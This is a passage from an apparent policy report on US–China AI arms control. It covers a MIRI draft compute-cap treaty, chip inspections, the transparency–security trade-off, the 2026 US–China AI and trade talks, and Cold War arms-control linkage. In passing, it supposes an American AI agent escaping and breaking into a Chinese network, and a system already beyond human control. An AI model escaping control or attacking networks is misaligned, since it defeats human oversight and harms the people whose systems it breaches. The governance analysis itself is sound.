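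This step already involves the dispute over export controls. A complete Chinese register would include smuggled chips, and Washington could use it to trace them. Beijing would probably want an amnesty first, or leave those chips off the list. Some of the relevant chips are also in third countries. A data centre in the Gulf, for example, might hold American chips and rent them to a Chinese company. The host government would have to join the agreement and admit inspectors, or the two powers would have to agree on how to pressure it.

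Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because few companies make the essential parts. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors used in AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. China's domestic supply chain is still emerging.

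A US–Chinese cap would therefore need inspectors in factories in Taiwan, which China claims. Scher and colleagues suggest following a nuclear precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. Taiwan could make a similar declaration about an AI treaty without signing it as a state.

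The precedent might settle the legal question, but members would still have to agree on who does the inspecting. MIRI's inspectorate would answer to a council on which China had a veto, and the draft also supports China's own efforts to verify compliance. Taiwan's government might see Chinese officials in TSMC's factories as a threat, while Beijing might object to any arrangement that treated Taiwan as separate. Article VI would halt AI chip production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. If a crisis kept them out of Taiwan, members would have to stop most of the world's production of advanced AI chips or ignore the rule.

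The draft is stricter about chip-making equipment than about chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing more. Members could normally sell chips to one another, but every sale of equipment, even within one country, would need the consent of the whole council. The United States and China could therefore each block the sale of a lithography machine to a factory in the other country. Article VIII would also restrict research into better chips and better ways of making them. Since Chinese chipmakers are behind, this would preserve a gap that China is trying to close.

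Under Article VII, inspectors could check what the chips are doing by watching data centres through cameras, measuring their power use and network traffic, and rerunning some of the work that operators had declared. If inspectors still couldn't tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and intelligence agencies to resist, so they would allow more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites. They concede that some members might see this as unfair. It would also make sensitive sites an obvious place for a government to cheat.

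### What inspectors might learn

A government may refuse inspections even if it has nothing to hide. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring strict enough to reveal cheating may also reveal things an enemy could exploit, such as weaknesses in a base's defences. They call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main obstacle to arms control.

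In their model, one state is tempted to arm and another monitors it. A secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability *a* in each period. If it fails, the monitor detects it with probability *t*. The attempt costs *k*, and success is worth *G* more to the arming state than the punishment that follows detection. Let *S* be the total that the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and *d* the weight on the next period, as before. Monitoring can deter cheating if

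*d* × [*a* + *t* × (1 − *a*)] × *S* ≥ *d* × *a* × *G* − *k*.

The left side is the largest reward for compliance that the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected gain from cheating. Suppose *d* is 0.9, *S* is 10, *G* is 50 and *k* is 1. The monitor must detect at least 32% of failed attempts if a secret attempt has a 10% chance of success each period, and at least 86% if the chance is 20%. AI probably resembles the harder case, since a hidden cluster could complete a forbidden run within weeks.

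The arming state can also accept only so much monitoring. If inspections reveal so much that the other side would do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by honouring the deal, the deal will fail. An agreement with inspections is possible only if some level of monitoring is both strict enough to deter cheating and safe enough to accept.

Coe and Vaynman examine three periods of arms competition that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and his Special Security Office. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but the office that had concealed them also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear spies. Between the world wars, the great powers limited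 battleships, which spies could count without entering a shipyard. They failed to limit land and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspections would show how far its stocks of war material had fallen.

The model implies that states would always reach a deal if monitoring carried no security risk. But Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are seriously open to a deal. Even if monitoring were risk-free, Washington and Beijing could fail to agree on a cap because one of them preferred to keep racing.

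Much of what AI inspectors need to see is sensitive, and a register of chips, for example, would also serve as a list of targets. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because members could more easily disable the chips of a state that broke the agreement. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a different scenario, in which countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. That threat works only if each country can see what the others are doing. Inspections under a treaty would provide the same visibility, and a government could use it in a conflict over Taiwan unrelated to the cap.

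Permitted training would also expose commercial secrets. For medium-sized runs, the MIRI draft would give inspectors supervised access to all the training code and data, and copies of the model on request. Inspectors could learn a rival's methods even though they couldn't take data out of the building.

A compute cap makes one part of inspection easier. It bans every large training run, so inspectors don't have to find out whether a model is meant for civilian or military use. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could similarly have made mechanised armies easier to limit by banning all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones, though the economic cost might have been too high.

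### When civilian and military uses look alike

According to *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023), how bad the trade-off is for a technology depends on how easily an observer can distinguish its military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and that access reveals more about other things when the technology is widely used.

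They examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, some of which changed category over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses are easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of monitoring | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none |
| **They are hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

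Technologies with more uses can be harder to limit by agreement. The same nuclear facility can make fuel for a power station or a bomb, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, which helps explain why governments accept the visits. Satellites became harder to limit as their uses multiplied. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the inspections needed to check such a ban could reveal too much about other American systems.

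Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into what they call a "dead zone" for arms control, where a technology has many uses and its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart. Military AI will probably look like civilian AI except in its code. Governments will be reluctant to show that code to inspectors, because the same algorithms may run many other military and commercial systems.

This forecast is more convincing for a ban on military AI than for a compute cap. It is based on cases of weapons and the vehicles that carry them, and excludes components such as microprocessors. Inspectors enforcing a cap would have to distinguish training from inference, regardless of the customer. According to Scher and colleagues, training with 2025 algorithms needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so the difference is partly physical.

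The second half of the forecast still applies to a cap. One data centre might serve a hospital, a car company and an air force, and an inspector checking for forbidden training could learn about all three. Article V would reduce the problem by encouraging members to keep AI chips separate from other computers, which would make a data centre a little more like an isolated nuclear plant. But Scher and colleagues admit that operators often mix the two and that the benefits of separating them might not justify the effort.

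### Checking chips without exposing secrets

American and Soviet negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they wanted to ban some missiles without exposing others. The United States first proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then decided it couldn't safely accept them itself. According to Coe and Vaynman, the negotiators settled on narrower inspections, which included a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was banned without revealing technical details of the permitted missiles.

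The closest equivalent for AI may be linking chips with slow network cables. Chips linked this way can run existing models but can't easily train large new ones, and an inspector can check a cable without reading anyone's data. The method works only while training needs fast connections, so the MIRI draft would restrict research into training across scattered computers.

Chips that could report securely on their own use would reduce the need for inspectors to visit data centres. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could withstand secret cheating by a capable government. In November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate and thought it would still take two to five years. Until the mechanisms are ready, they expect that either inspectors will need continuous access to data centres or owners will have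 to keep their chips switched off. A cap adopted before then would therefore be the hardest to separate from military secrets.

The new chips could also cause a dispute. In the MIRI draft, the mechanisms could let the council disable chips remotely. If China already fears security flaws in Nvidia's H200, it is unlikely to welcome chips that it and the United States would have shared power to shut down.

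Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral inspectorate could, in principle, avoid the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying. But each side would have to trust it to report violations and to keep out the other's spies, which the inspectors in Iraq failed to do. The MIRI draft relies partly on American and Chinese inspectors, which makes it harder for a neutral body to hide a violation but puts each country's officials inside the other's data centres.

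### Paying in chips

A government that expects to lose from a cap may want chips in return for signing, but more chips would also make it easier to break the cap. At 10¹⁵ calculations per second per chip, the 75,000 H200s that the United States cleared some Chinese companies to buy in May 2026 could in theory let one buyer reach the MIRI limit in less than four hours. If that buyer hid only 1% of its chips, those chips could reach it in about fifteen days.

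The danger reduces what both governments gain from the agreement. In the earlier example, a worried government could give up as much as 4 units in return for the limit. If the chips it handed over raised the risk of catastrophe under the limit from 2% to 5%, the added risk would use up 3 of those units. The other government might also see more danger, gain less from the limit and ask for more in return. If it were given more chips, the risk would rise again.

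Monitoring the chips would solve part of the problem. Under the MIRI draft, any large cluster that a member bought would go into a declared facility. Scher and colleagues treat the right to own and make chips under supervision as a reason to join. As long as inspections worked, the extra chips could run existing models but couldn't train forbidden ones. But if the buyer expelled the inspectors, a larger stock of chips would shorten its breakout time, the time between deciding to build a forbidden system and succeeding. The draft would therefore let the council limit annual chip production, which would also limit how many chips were available as payment.

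Slow cables wouldn't prevent a breakout, because a government that had expelled the inspectors could replace the cables. Renting out chips that stayed abroad would be safer for the seller, who could cut off access at once. But Beijing would have to send its data to a rival's computers and depend on the rival's goodwill, and it is building its own chip industry to escape that kind of dependence. Selling chip-making equipment, which Beijing may want more than chips, would do the most lasting damage to the cap.

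Tariff cuts or market access wouldn't directly add computing power, but they would tie the cap to trade. China might stop complying if a later American president restored the tariffs. A payment completed at signing would avoid this because neither side could withdraw it, but for the same reason it wouldn't discourage later cheating.

The two governments could also agree to loosen chip controls once the cap is in place. One major reason the United States withholds chips is that China could use them to train more powerful models. If inspectors could reliably show that China wasn't doing this, the United States could sell it more chips at less risk. But China would have to accept inspections before it got anything in return, and trust the United States to follow through.

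### Three agreements compared

How easily an agreement can be separated from disputes over chips, trade and military power depends on what it covers. A channel for communicating about AI incidents or a promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches is much easier to separate than a cap on AI development.

| | Incident channel | Human control of nuclear launch | Compute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
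| **What must each side reveal?** | Only the incidents it chooses to report | Nothing, unless the other side wants proof | Its chips, how it uses them, and some training code |
| **Who loses?** | Hardly anyone, though reports may be embarrassing | A state that wants automated launch | AI developers, and whichever state would have gained more from continued training |
| **Which disputes does it touch?** | Hacking and espionage | Nuclear weapons | Export controls, Taiwan, military secrecy and relations with third countries |

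A channel for reporting AI incidents cannot be completely separated from military power. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese network, a warning from Washington would reveal some of what American systems can do, and Beijing might suspect that the attack was deliberate. But each government decides what to report, so neither has to accept inspectors.

In 2024, the United States and China affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This promise is easy to keep separate from chips, trade and military power mainly because nobody checks it. Checking would require access to the systems that control nuclear weapons, which are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

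Both agreements fit Vaynman and Volpe's advice to manage how states use a technology like AI and not its development. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that this approach lets others respond to a violation only after the damage is done. A delayed response may be tolerable for some cyberattacks, but it would be useless against a system that had already escaped human control.

A looser cap than MIRI's would be easier to separate from chips, trade and military power. If the limit were 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ calculations per second, would need about three years to reach it. Intelligence agencies can probably find clusters of that size on their own, much as spies found battleships in the 1920s. Governments would still need inspectors to tell training from inference in the largest data centres, but they could worry less about smuggled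 chips and small shipments from Taiwan. However, they would have to allow much larger training runs, some of which might produce the systems the cap was meant to prevent.

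## What the United States and China have linked and kept apart in their talks on AI

China has sometimes broken off talks with the United States on one subject because of a dispute over another. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several regular meetings between the two countries' armed forces. It also suspended talks on climate change, illegal drugs and other subjects unrelated to the visit.

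Some of these talks resumed much sooner than others. Biden and Xi agreed to restart the climate talks in November 2022, about three months after they were suspended. They did not agree to revive the military talks until they met in California in November 2023, and defence officials held their next policy talks in January 2024.

In July 2024 China suspended consultations on arms control and non-proliferation, this time over American arms sales to Taiwan. It is unclear whether they restarted. In September 2026 Trump was still urging China to join three-way arms control negotiations with Russia, according to the White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Two months later he, Xi and Vladimir Putin agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*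 (2026).

Taiwan was the cause both times, whereas China has tended to answer American chip controls with trade measures. When the United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment in December 2024, China responded the next day by banning exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. If China keeps to this pattern, an arms sale to Taiwan would endanger an AI dialogue more than a new export control would. But there are only a few cases, and Chinese officials did bring up chips at the first official talks on AI.

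### Geneva and the promise on nuclear weapons

At the same California meeting that revived the military talks, Biden and Xi agreed that their officials would discuss the risks of AI. The officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026), an article in The Economist, people familiar with the talks say that the Chinese delegates refused to discuss AI safety unless the United States first lifted its export controls on advanced chips.

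China's foreign ministry gave a milder account. It said that its delegation had objected sternly to American restrictions on Chinese AI, but also that the two sides had exchanged views on the technology's risks and global governance. In both accounts, China complained about chip controls even though the agenda was limited to AI. They differ on whether China refused to discuss anything else until those controls were removed. Neither government wanted the blame for a meeting that achieved little, so each had a reason to favor its own account.

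Biden and Xi promised in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, six months after the Geneva talks and four months after China suspended the arms control consultations. They could make the promise without those consultations because nobody checks it. The American chip controls and the Chinese ban on metal exports followed about two weeks later, and neither government withdrew the promise. This is only weak evidence that the promise was insulated from the trade restrictions, since withdrawing it would have gained them nothing.

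### Export controls in the trade talks

American officials have tried to keep chips out of AI talks, but they have bargained over export controls in trade talks. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a fact sheet on Trump's meeting with Xi in South Korea, China agreed to end its export controls on rare earths and its retaliation against American chip companies. Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China* reports that in return, the United States delayed a rule extending its export restrictions to affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, suspended the rule for one year.

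The Economist reports that Trump and Xi also agreed at that meeting to "work together" on AI. China could reasonably conclude that American export controls are negotiable if it offers something the United States badly needs, such as rare earths. Washington may not have valued a promise to make AI safer as much.

The Beijing summit of May 2026, where Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue, also produced a large trade package. China agreed to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year through 2028, according to Fortune (2026). China's Commerce Ministry also announced mutual tariff cuts, but the White House left tariffs out of its fact sheet.

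The Federal's *White House fact sheet on Trump’s China visit highlights trade deals* noted that the fact sheet also left out Taiwan, which reportedly featured prominently in the private talks. The website Sea and Job reported that Trump afterwards called a possible arms package for Taiwan a "negotiating chip". He didn't say what he wanted in exchange. Published summit documents are therefore a poor guide to which subjects the leaders traded against each other in private.

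The United States tightened its chip rules after agreeing to talk with China about AI, and preparations for the dialogue continued. On 31 May, about two weeks after the summit, the Bureau of Industry and Security published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which clarified that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China even if the companies operate elsewhere.

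### The September package

On 20 September, a few days before Xi's state visit to Washington, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. They discussed AI, trade and investment for hours, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. They agreed to set up the AI dialogue, and the Americans proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as part of consultations on economic and trade issues.

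US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls were not on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI. The Americans had put AI into the trade talks while keeping chips out of the AI discussion. China had reportedly resisted separating chips from AI in Geneva. It may have accepted the separation in New York because it could raise chips elsewhere in the same talks, but neither government has said so.

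After the summit that followed, the White House covered all these subjects in one fact sheet. It said that the two countries had established a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and would create a channel for communicating about incidents (quoted in the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). It also announced that China would import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in each of 2027 and 2028, that $30 billion of goods in each direction would get better tariff treatment, and that the Atlanta zoo would receive two giant pandas.

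China confirmed the main points on AI. In its account of the talks, Xi told Trump that they could continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology (Stan, *‘Always under human control’*, 2026). Both governments announced the incident channel and promised to work faster on military crisis communications (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

This was a package in the sense that the governments discussed and announced the subjects together. One side may have accepted the AI dialogue partly to get the tariff cuts, which would be negotiation linkage, but the published terms don't show this. They don't show enforcement linkage either. For example, none of them allows China to stop buying coal if the United States fails to report an AI incident.

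The trade promises weren't especially firm. The tariff cuts were only recommendations, and the first accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in November, still gave no start date for the cuts.

Greer hoped the two governments would agree on a list of "non-sensitive" products that they could treat as "a class unto themselves" when they considered new trade measures, so that trade in those goods could survive future disputes. The American imports on the list include toys, small appliances and children's car seats. Officials can insulate these goods because neither country's security depends on them, a condition that AI chips could hardly meet.

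Bessent again discussed AI and trade together in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue would let the two countries exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also promised further work on tariff cuts, farm purchases and investment. In the reported remarks, he did not make progress on either AI or trade a condition for progress on the other.

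### New chip curbs before the Shenzhen meeting

Six days later, and three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department announced new chip controls. Chinese companies had been getting around the existing controls by renting computing power from data centres in other countries. Under the new rule, data centres anywhere in the world need an American licence to provide companies headquartered in China with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips, as CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* explained. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil.

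EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold for certain data-centre access at 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of computing power used in American export rules. An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which could in theory reach the MIRI draft's training limit in about fifteen days. The United States was therefore using export rules to control clusters of a size that inspectors would have to find under a strict compute cap.

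China's Commerce Ministry said the curbs departed from the "important consensus" between the two leaders. It threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The leaders still met two days later.

| Date in November 2026 | Chips and trade | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
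| 10 | Bessent promises further work on tariff cuts and farm trade | In the same speech, he previews the AI dialogue |
| 13 | The new US–China Board of Trade holds its first meeting, by video | |
| 16 | The United States announces the chip curbs | |
| 17 | China threatens countermeasures | |
| 19 | Trump and Xi leave the chip dispute unresolved | They pledge greater cooperation on AI |
| 20 | Bessent defends the chip restrictions | Trump announces plans for "joint guardrails" |
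| 23–24 | Officials hold their first farm trade talks under the Board of Trade | |

The two governments gave different accounts of what the leaders had agreed on AI. China promised greater cooperation in its readout, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called on both countries to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control (Rediff, 2026). Bessent described a more specific understanding, that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. But VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

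Trump was even vaguer about guardrails. He had told NBC News that having them "at least at a minimal level" would be a good thing, but when asked what that meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to B.T.'s *Trump* (2026), a Danish report based on Reuters.

### How much the November meeting shows about insulation

China had broken off the climate talks in 2022, but it chose not to break off the AI talks in response to the chip curbs in November 2026, even though this would have been an easy way to protest. This suggests that the AI talks were somewhat insulated from the dispute over chips, at least for a few days.

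But China may have kept talking to protect the rest of the relationship. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero told Bloomberg that "Trump is Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls, and that restoring China's controls on rare earths would destroy the trade truce. On this account, the AI talks continued because they were connected to trade and to the leaders' friendship, so they could end if China gave up on the truce or another president took office.

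The meeting is weaker evidence of how a compute cap would fare, because neither side had accepted a burdensome limit. Suppose an incident channel gives a government a yearly benefit of 1 unit and imposes a burden of 0.1. The channel would still be worth keeping if a quarrel destroyed almost 90% of its benefit. A cap with a benefit of 5 and a burden of 4 would stop being worthwhile if it lost just over 20% of its benefit. A government that found the cap burdensome might even welcome a quarrel as an excuse to leave.

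Talks that demand little of either government can also be easier to break off. China lost little by suspending the climate talks, so suspending them was a convenient way to show anger. Leaving a compute cap would be riskier, since the other side might start a forbidden training run. A cap could therefore survive some minor disputes that would end a dialogue, as long as both governments still thought it was worth the limits it put on them.

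The new dispute facing the November talks was about chips, which China had usually handled through trade, but its suspensions of talks in 2022 and 2024 were over Taiwan. Data centres already serving Chinese companies had 90 days to get licences, according to NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole*, so the full effects of the chip dispute would come after the summit. China would also have an easy way to retaliate in late November, when its suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports was due to expire.

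American behaviour shows a different kind of separation. In September the administration delayed announcing new tariffs until after the summit, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. In November it announced the chip curbs just before the leaders met. It timed the tariff announcement to protect the atmosphere at the summit but did not let the AI talks delay export controls. China would have reason to doubt that joining an AI agreement would protect it from later restrictions on chips.

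### One negotiator for AI and trade

Bessent speaks for the United States on both the AI dialogue and trade. He Lifeng, who met him in New York, is China's lead official for economic and trade affairs with the United States, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025). The American delegation in Geneva had consisted of security officials and technical experts.

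Using the same negotiators makes it easier to trade concessions across subjects. Bessent and He can each see what the other side wants on tariffs, minerals and AI, and can link these subjects without bringing in a separate team. Using the same negotiators could also make threats more believable, because Bessent, unlike the division managers in Neubauer's example, has influence over more than one subject. NDTV Profit reported that the Commerce Department issued the November curbs at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Bessent could plausibly threaten tighter chip controls if China broke an AI agreement.

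However, the issues were linked in Geneva even though separate negotiators handled them. China wanted relief from chip controls and would probably have raised them whoever was negotiating. Using one negotiator has not produced an open exchange of chips for safety either. Asked about competition between the two countries, Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with" it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He is also more hawkish on China than Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who has favoured selling it American chips. Bessent therefore seems more likely to threaten to restrict chips than to offer them in exchange for concessions.

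Technical staff could keep some of the work on AI separate from trade. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that an incident channel would need dedicated staff, domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and an agreed threshold for notifying the other government. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful when tensions rose if the two sides protected sensitive information. Engineers who exchanged warnings every month would have less reason to discuss tariffs than Bessent and He do, though their governments could still order them to stop the exchanges.

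It is not clear whether this work has started. The White House had promised another exchange by November. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that officials were expected to hold their first dialogue on AI safety around the Shenzhen summit, but as of 25 November no public report had confirmed that the dialogue took place. McGuire said after the September summit that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could allow.

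The timing of the talks could also link AI and trade. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Bessent and He may have to negotiate AI guardrails and an extension of the truce in the same few weeks, and China could ask for relief from the November curbs in return for either. If the AI dialogue continued after the truce collapsed, that would be much stronger evidence than the Shenzhen meeting that the AI talks are insulated from trade disputes.

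## What US–Soviet and US–Russian arms control shows about linkage

Unlike the United States and China, Washington and Moscow have had several bilateral arms limits that later disputes could test. They have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons since the 1950s while backing opposite sides in wars, and they have tried most forms of linkage. In each case, the important facts are what a government tied to the limit, which government did so, and whether both sides kept observing the limit afterwards.

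### The 1963 test ban

In the 1950s the Soviet Union wanted a nuclear test ban to be part of a wider disarmament agreement that also covered conventional forces, according to ADST (2016), a collection of American diplomats' recollections. The United States and Britain, for their part, insisted that a test ban be part of complete disarmament, a condition they dropped in March 1959, according to a chronology in Time.

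The separate talks stalled too, mainly over how to check for underground tests, which can look like earthquakes. In February 1960 the United States proposed a ban in stages, starting with tests in the atmosphere, and the Soviet Union refused.

In June 1963 American officials were preparing to send the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21*, a declassified account, lists four subjects they considered: a comprehensive test ban, a partial one, an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a Soviet proposal for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. West Germany feared that such a pact would raise East Germany's diplomatic status and make reunification less likely, Time's *Cold War* reported. On 2 July the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, publicly offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in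 space and under water. The memorandum describes his offer as "linked ambiguously" to the non-aggression pact.

When Khrushchev met Harriman on 15 July, he withdrew an earlier offer to allow two or three inspections, which ended any hope of a comprehensive ban. He did not press for the pact. Harriman cabled that Khrushchev seemed ready to go ahead without it, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the meeting. Three days later the Soviet foreign minister was still stressing the pact's importance, as a list of telegrams from the Office of the Historian shows. But the negotiators initialled a treaty without it on 25 July, and in their joint communiqué they promised only to consult allies about the pact.

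Dropping the pact reduced the agreement's scope, and leaving out underground tests reduced its depth. The second change probably mattered more because, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, it removed the need for the inspections that worried the Kremlin. A treaty limited to testing would still have failed that July if it had banned underground tests.

McGuire credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with making the test ban possible. By his account, US–Soviet nuclear negotiations had produced nothing substantive before the crisis, and within nine months of it the two governments had agreed on both the test ban and a crisis hotline. Moscow turned down an American offer to discuss a narrow ban in 1960, more than two years before the crisis, which supports his account. Harriman thought instead that Khrushchev wanted to isolate China, which refused to join. Either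 motive could explain why Moscow wanted a treaty in 1963, and the treaty's narrower scope helps explain how the negotiators finished it in twelve days.

The ban has lasted for more than sixty years. It has 116 signatories, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, although France and China never signed. It also required little of the two main parties, which moved their tests underground and carried out most of their nuclear explosions after signing.

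### Reykjavik and the missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is a closer comparison, because the same two leaders discussed the same missiles first as part of a package and then separately. At their November 1985 summit, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to speed up work on an interim agreement about these land-based missiles, which both countries had aimed at targets in and around Europe. Early in 1986 Gorbachev proposed eliminating them and cutting long-range weapons if the United States abandoned its Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile defence research programme. According to *Milestones*, a US State Department history, negotiations continued for a year without significant progress on any one point.

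When the leaders met again in Reykjavik in October 1986, they nearly agreed on very deep cuts and even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The talks broke down because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI research to the laboratory and Reagan refused. In *National Security Decision Directive 260*, published by the Office of the Historian, Reagan complained that the Soviets had tied every area of arms control into a single package aimed at "killing" SDI.

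A supporter of comprehensive bargaining could point out that this package nearly succeeded. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for further SDI research by 30 October. But by then it was too late, because the Iran–Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan, and American commanders opposed giving up ballistic missiles because replacing them with conventional forces would require huge sums. The package offered far more than a treaty on one class of missile, but it required both governments to be ready to agree on every subject in the same few weeks.

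Gorbachev untied the package in February 1987, as his adviser Alexander Yakovlev had urged in a memorandum dated 25 February. The National Security Archive (2019) calls the memorandum the single most powerful argument for untying it. Yakovlev wrote mainly about domestic politics and gave little weight to Soviet security. Gorbachev told the Politburo that untying the package and cutting 1,000 of the most powerful missiles would make the biggest impression on world opinion, according to minutes from the National Security Archive.

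The Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva* records that on 28 February 1987 the Soviet negotiator told his American counterpart that Moscow had separated the INF talks from the rest but still meant to move quickly on long-range and space weapons. Reagan welcomed the decision three days later and said that American negotiators had been preparing a detailed treaty text (Reagan Library, 1987). He and Gorbachev signed the treaty that December.

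This is good evidence that the link to SDI had been blocking a treaty, since the leaders and the missiles stayed the same. But the link had also become easier to give up, because the less Soviet leaders feared SDI, the less they lost by signing without a limit on it. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, newly back from internal exile, argued publicly in February 1987 that Moscow could defeat a space-based defence at modest cost and should drop the package.

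The treaty was narrow but demanding. Savranskaya and Blanton point out in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States and gave up the Oka, one of its military's most advanced systems. In 1989 Moscow also dropped its demand that a treaty on long-range weapons depend on a new deal about missile defence, and the two sides signed the long-range weapons treaty, START I, in 1991.

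The INF Treaty stayed in force after the Soviet Union collapsed and for five years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. When the United States withdrew in August 2019, its objections were about the missiles themselves. It accused Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned, and American officials also complained that the treaty left China free to build such missiles.

### Nixon and Kissinger tie arms talks to Soviet conduct

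Two weeks after taking office, Richard Nixon explained his choice of linkage in a letter to his defence secretary, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969-1976, Volume I, Foundations of Foreign Policy*. The previous administration, he wrote, had tried to insulate agreements on matters of shared interest from conflicts elsewhere. He thought this might work for cultural or scientific exchanges but not for the crucial issues, where he believed cooperation in one place could not last long alongside crisis in another. The approach he rejected is close to what Knight and Singer now propose for AI talks.

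Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted Soviet help in ending the Vietnam War and settling the Middle East conflict. They knew Moscow was eager to start the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), and they delayed them. After Nixon met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, in February 1969, a State Department official judged that the Soviets were intrigued but "uneasy" about what linkage meant, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on that meeting. By spring, Dobrynin was telling an American diplomat that the delay had caused suspicion and distrust in Moscow.

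The SALT talks opened in November 1969, although Moscow had not delivered a settlement in Vietnam. Documents in the Office of the Historian's *A Key Point in Our Relationship* show that by early 1971 Kissinger and Dobrynin were discussing SALT, the status of Berlin and plans for a summit in one secret channel. The four powers occupying Berlin reached an agreement on the city that September. It is hard to say how much SALT contributed, because West Germany was also pressing Moscow by refusing to ratify their new treaty until the powers had settled Berlin.

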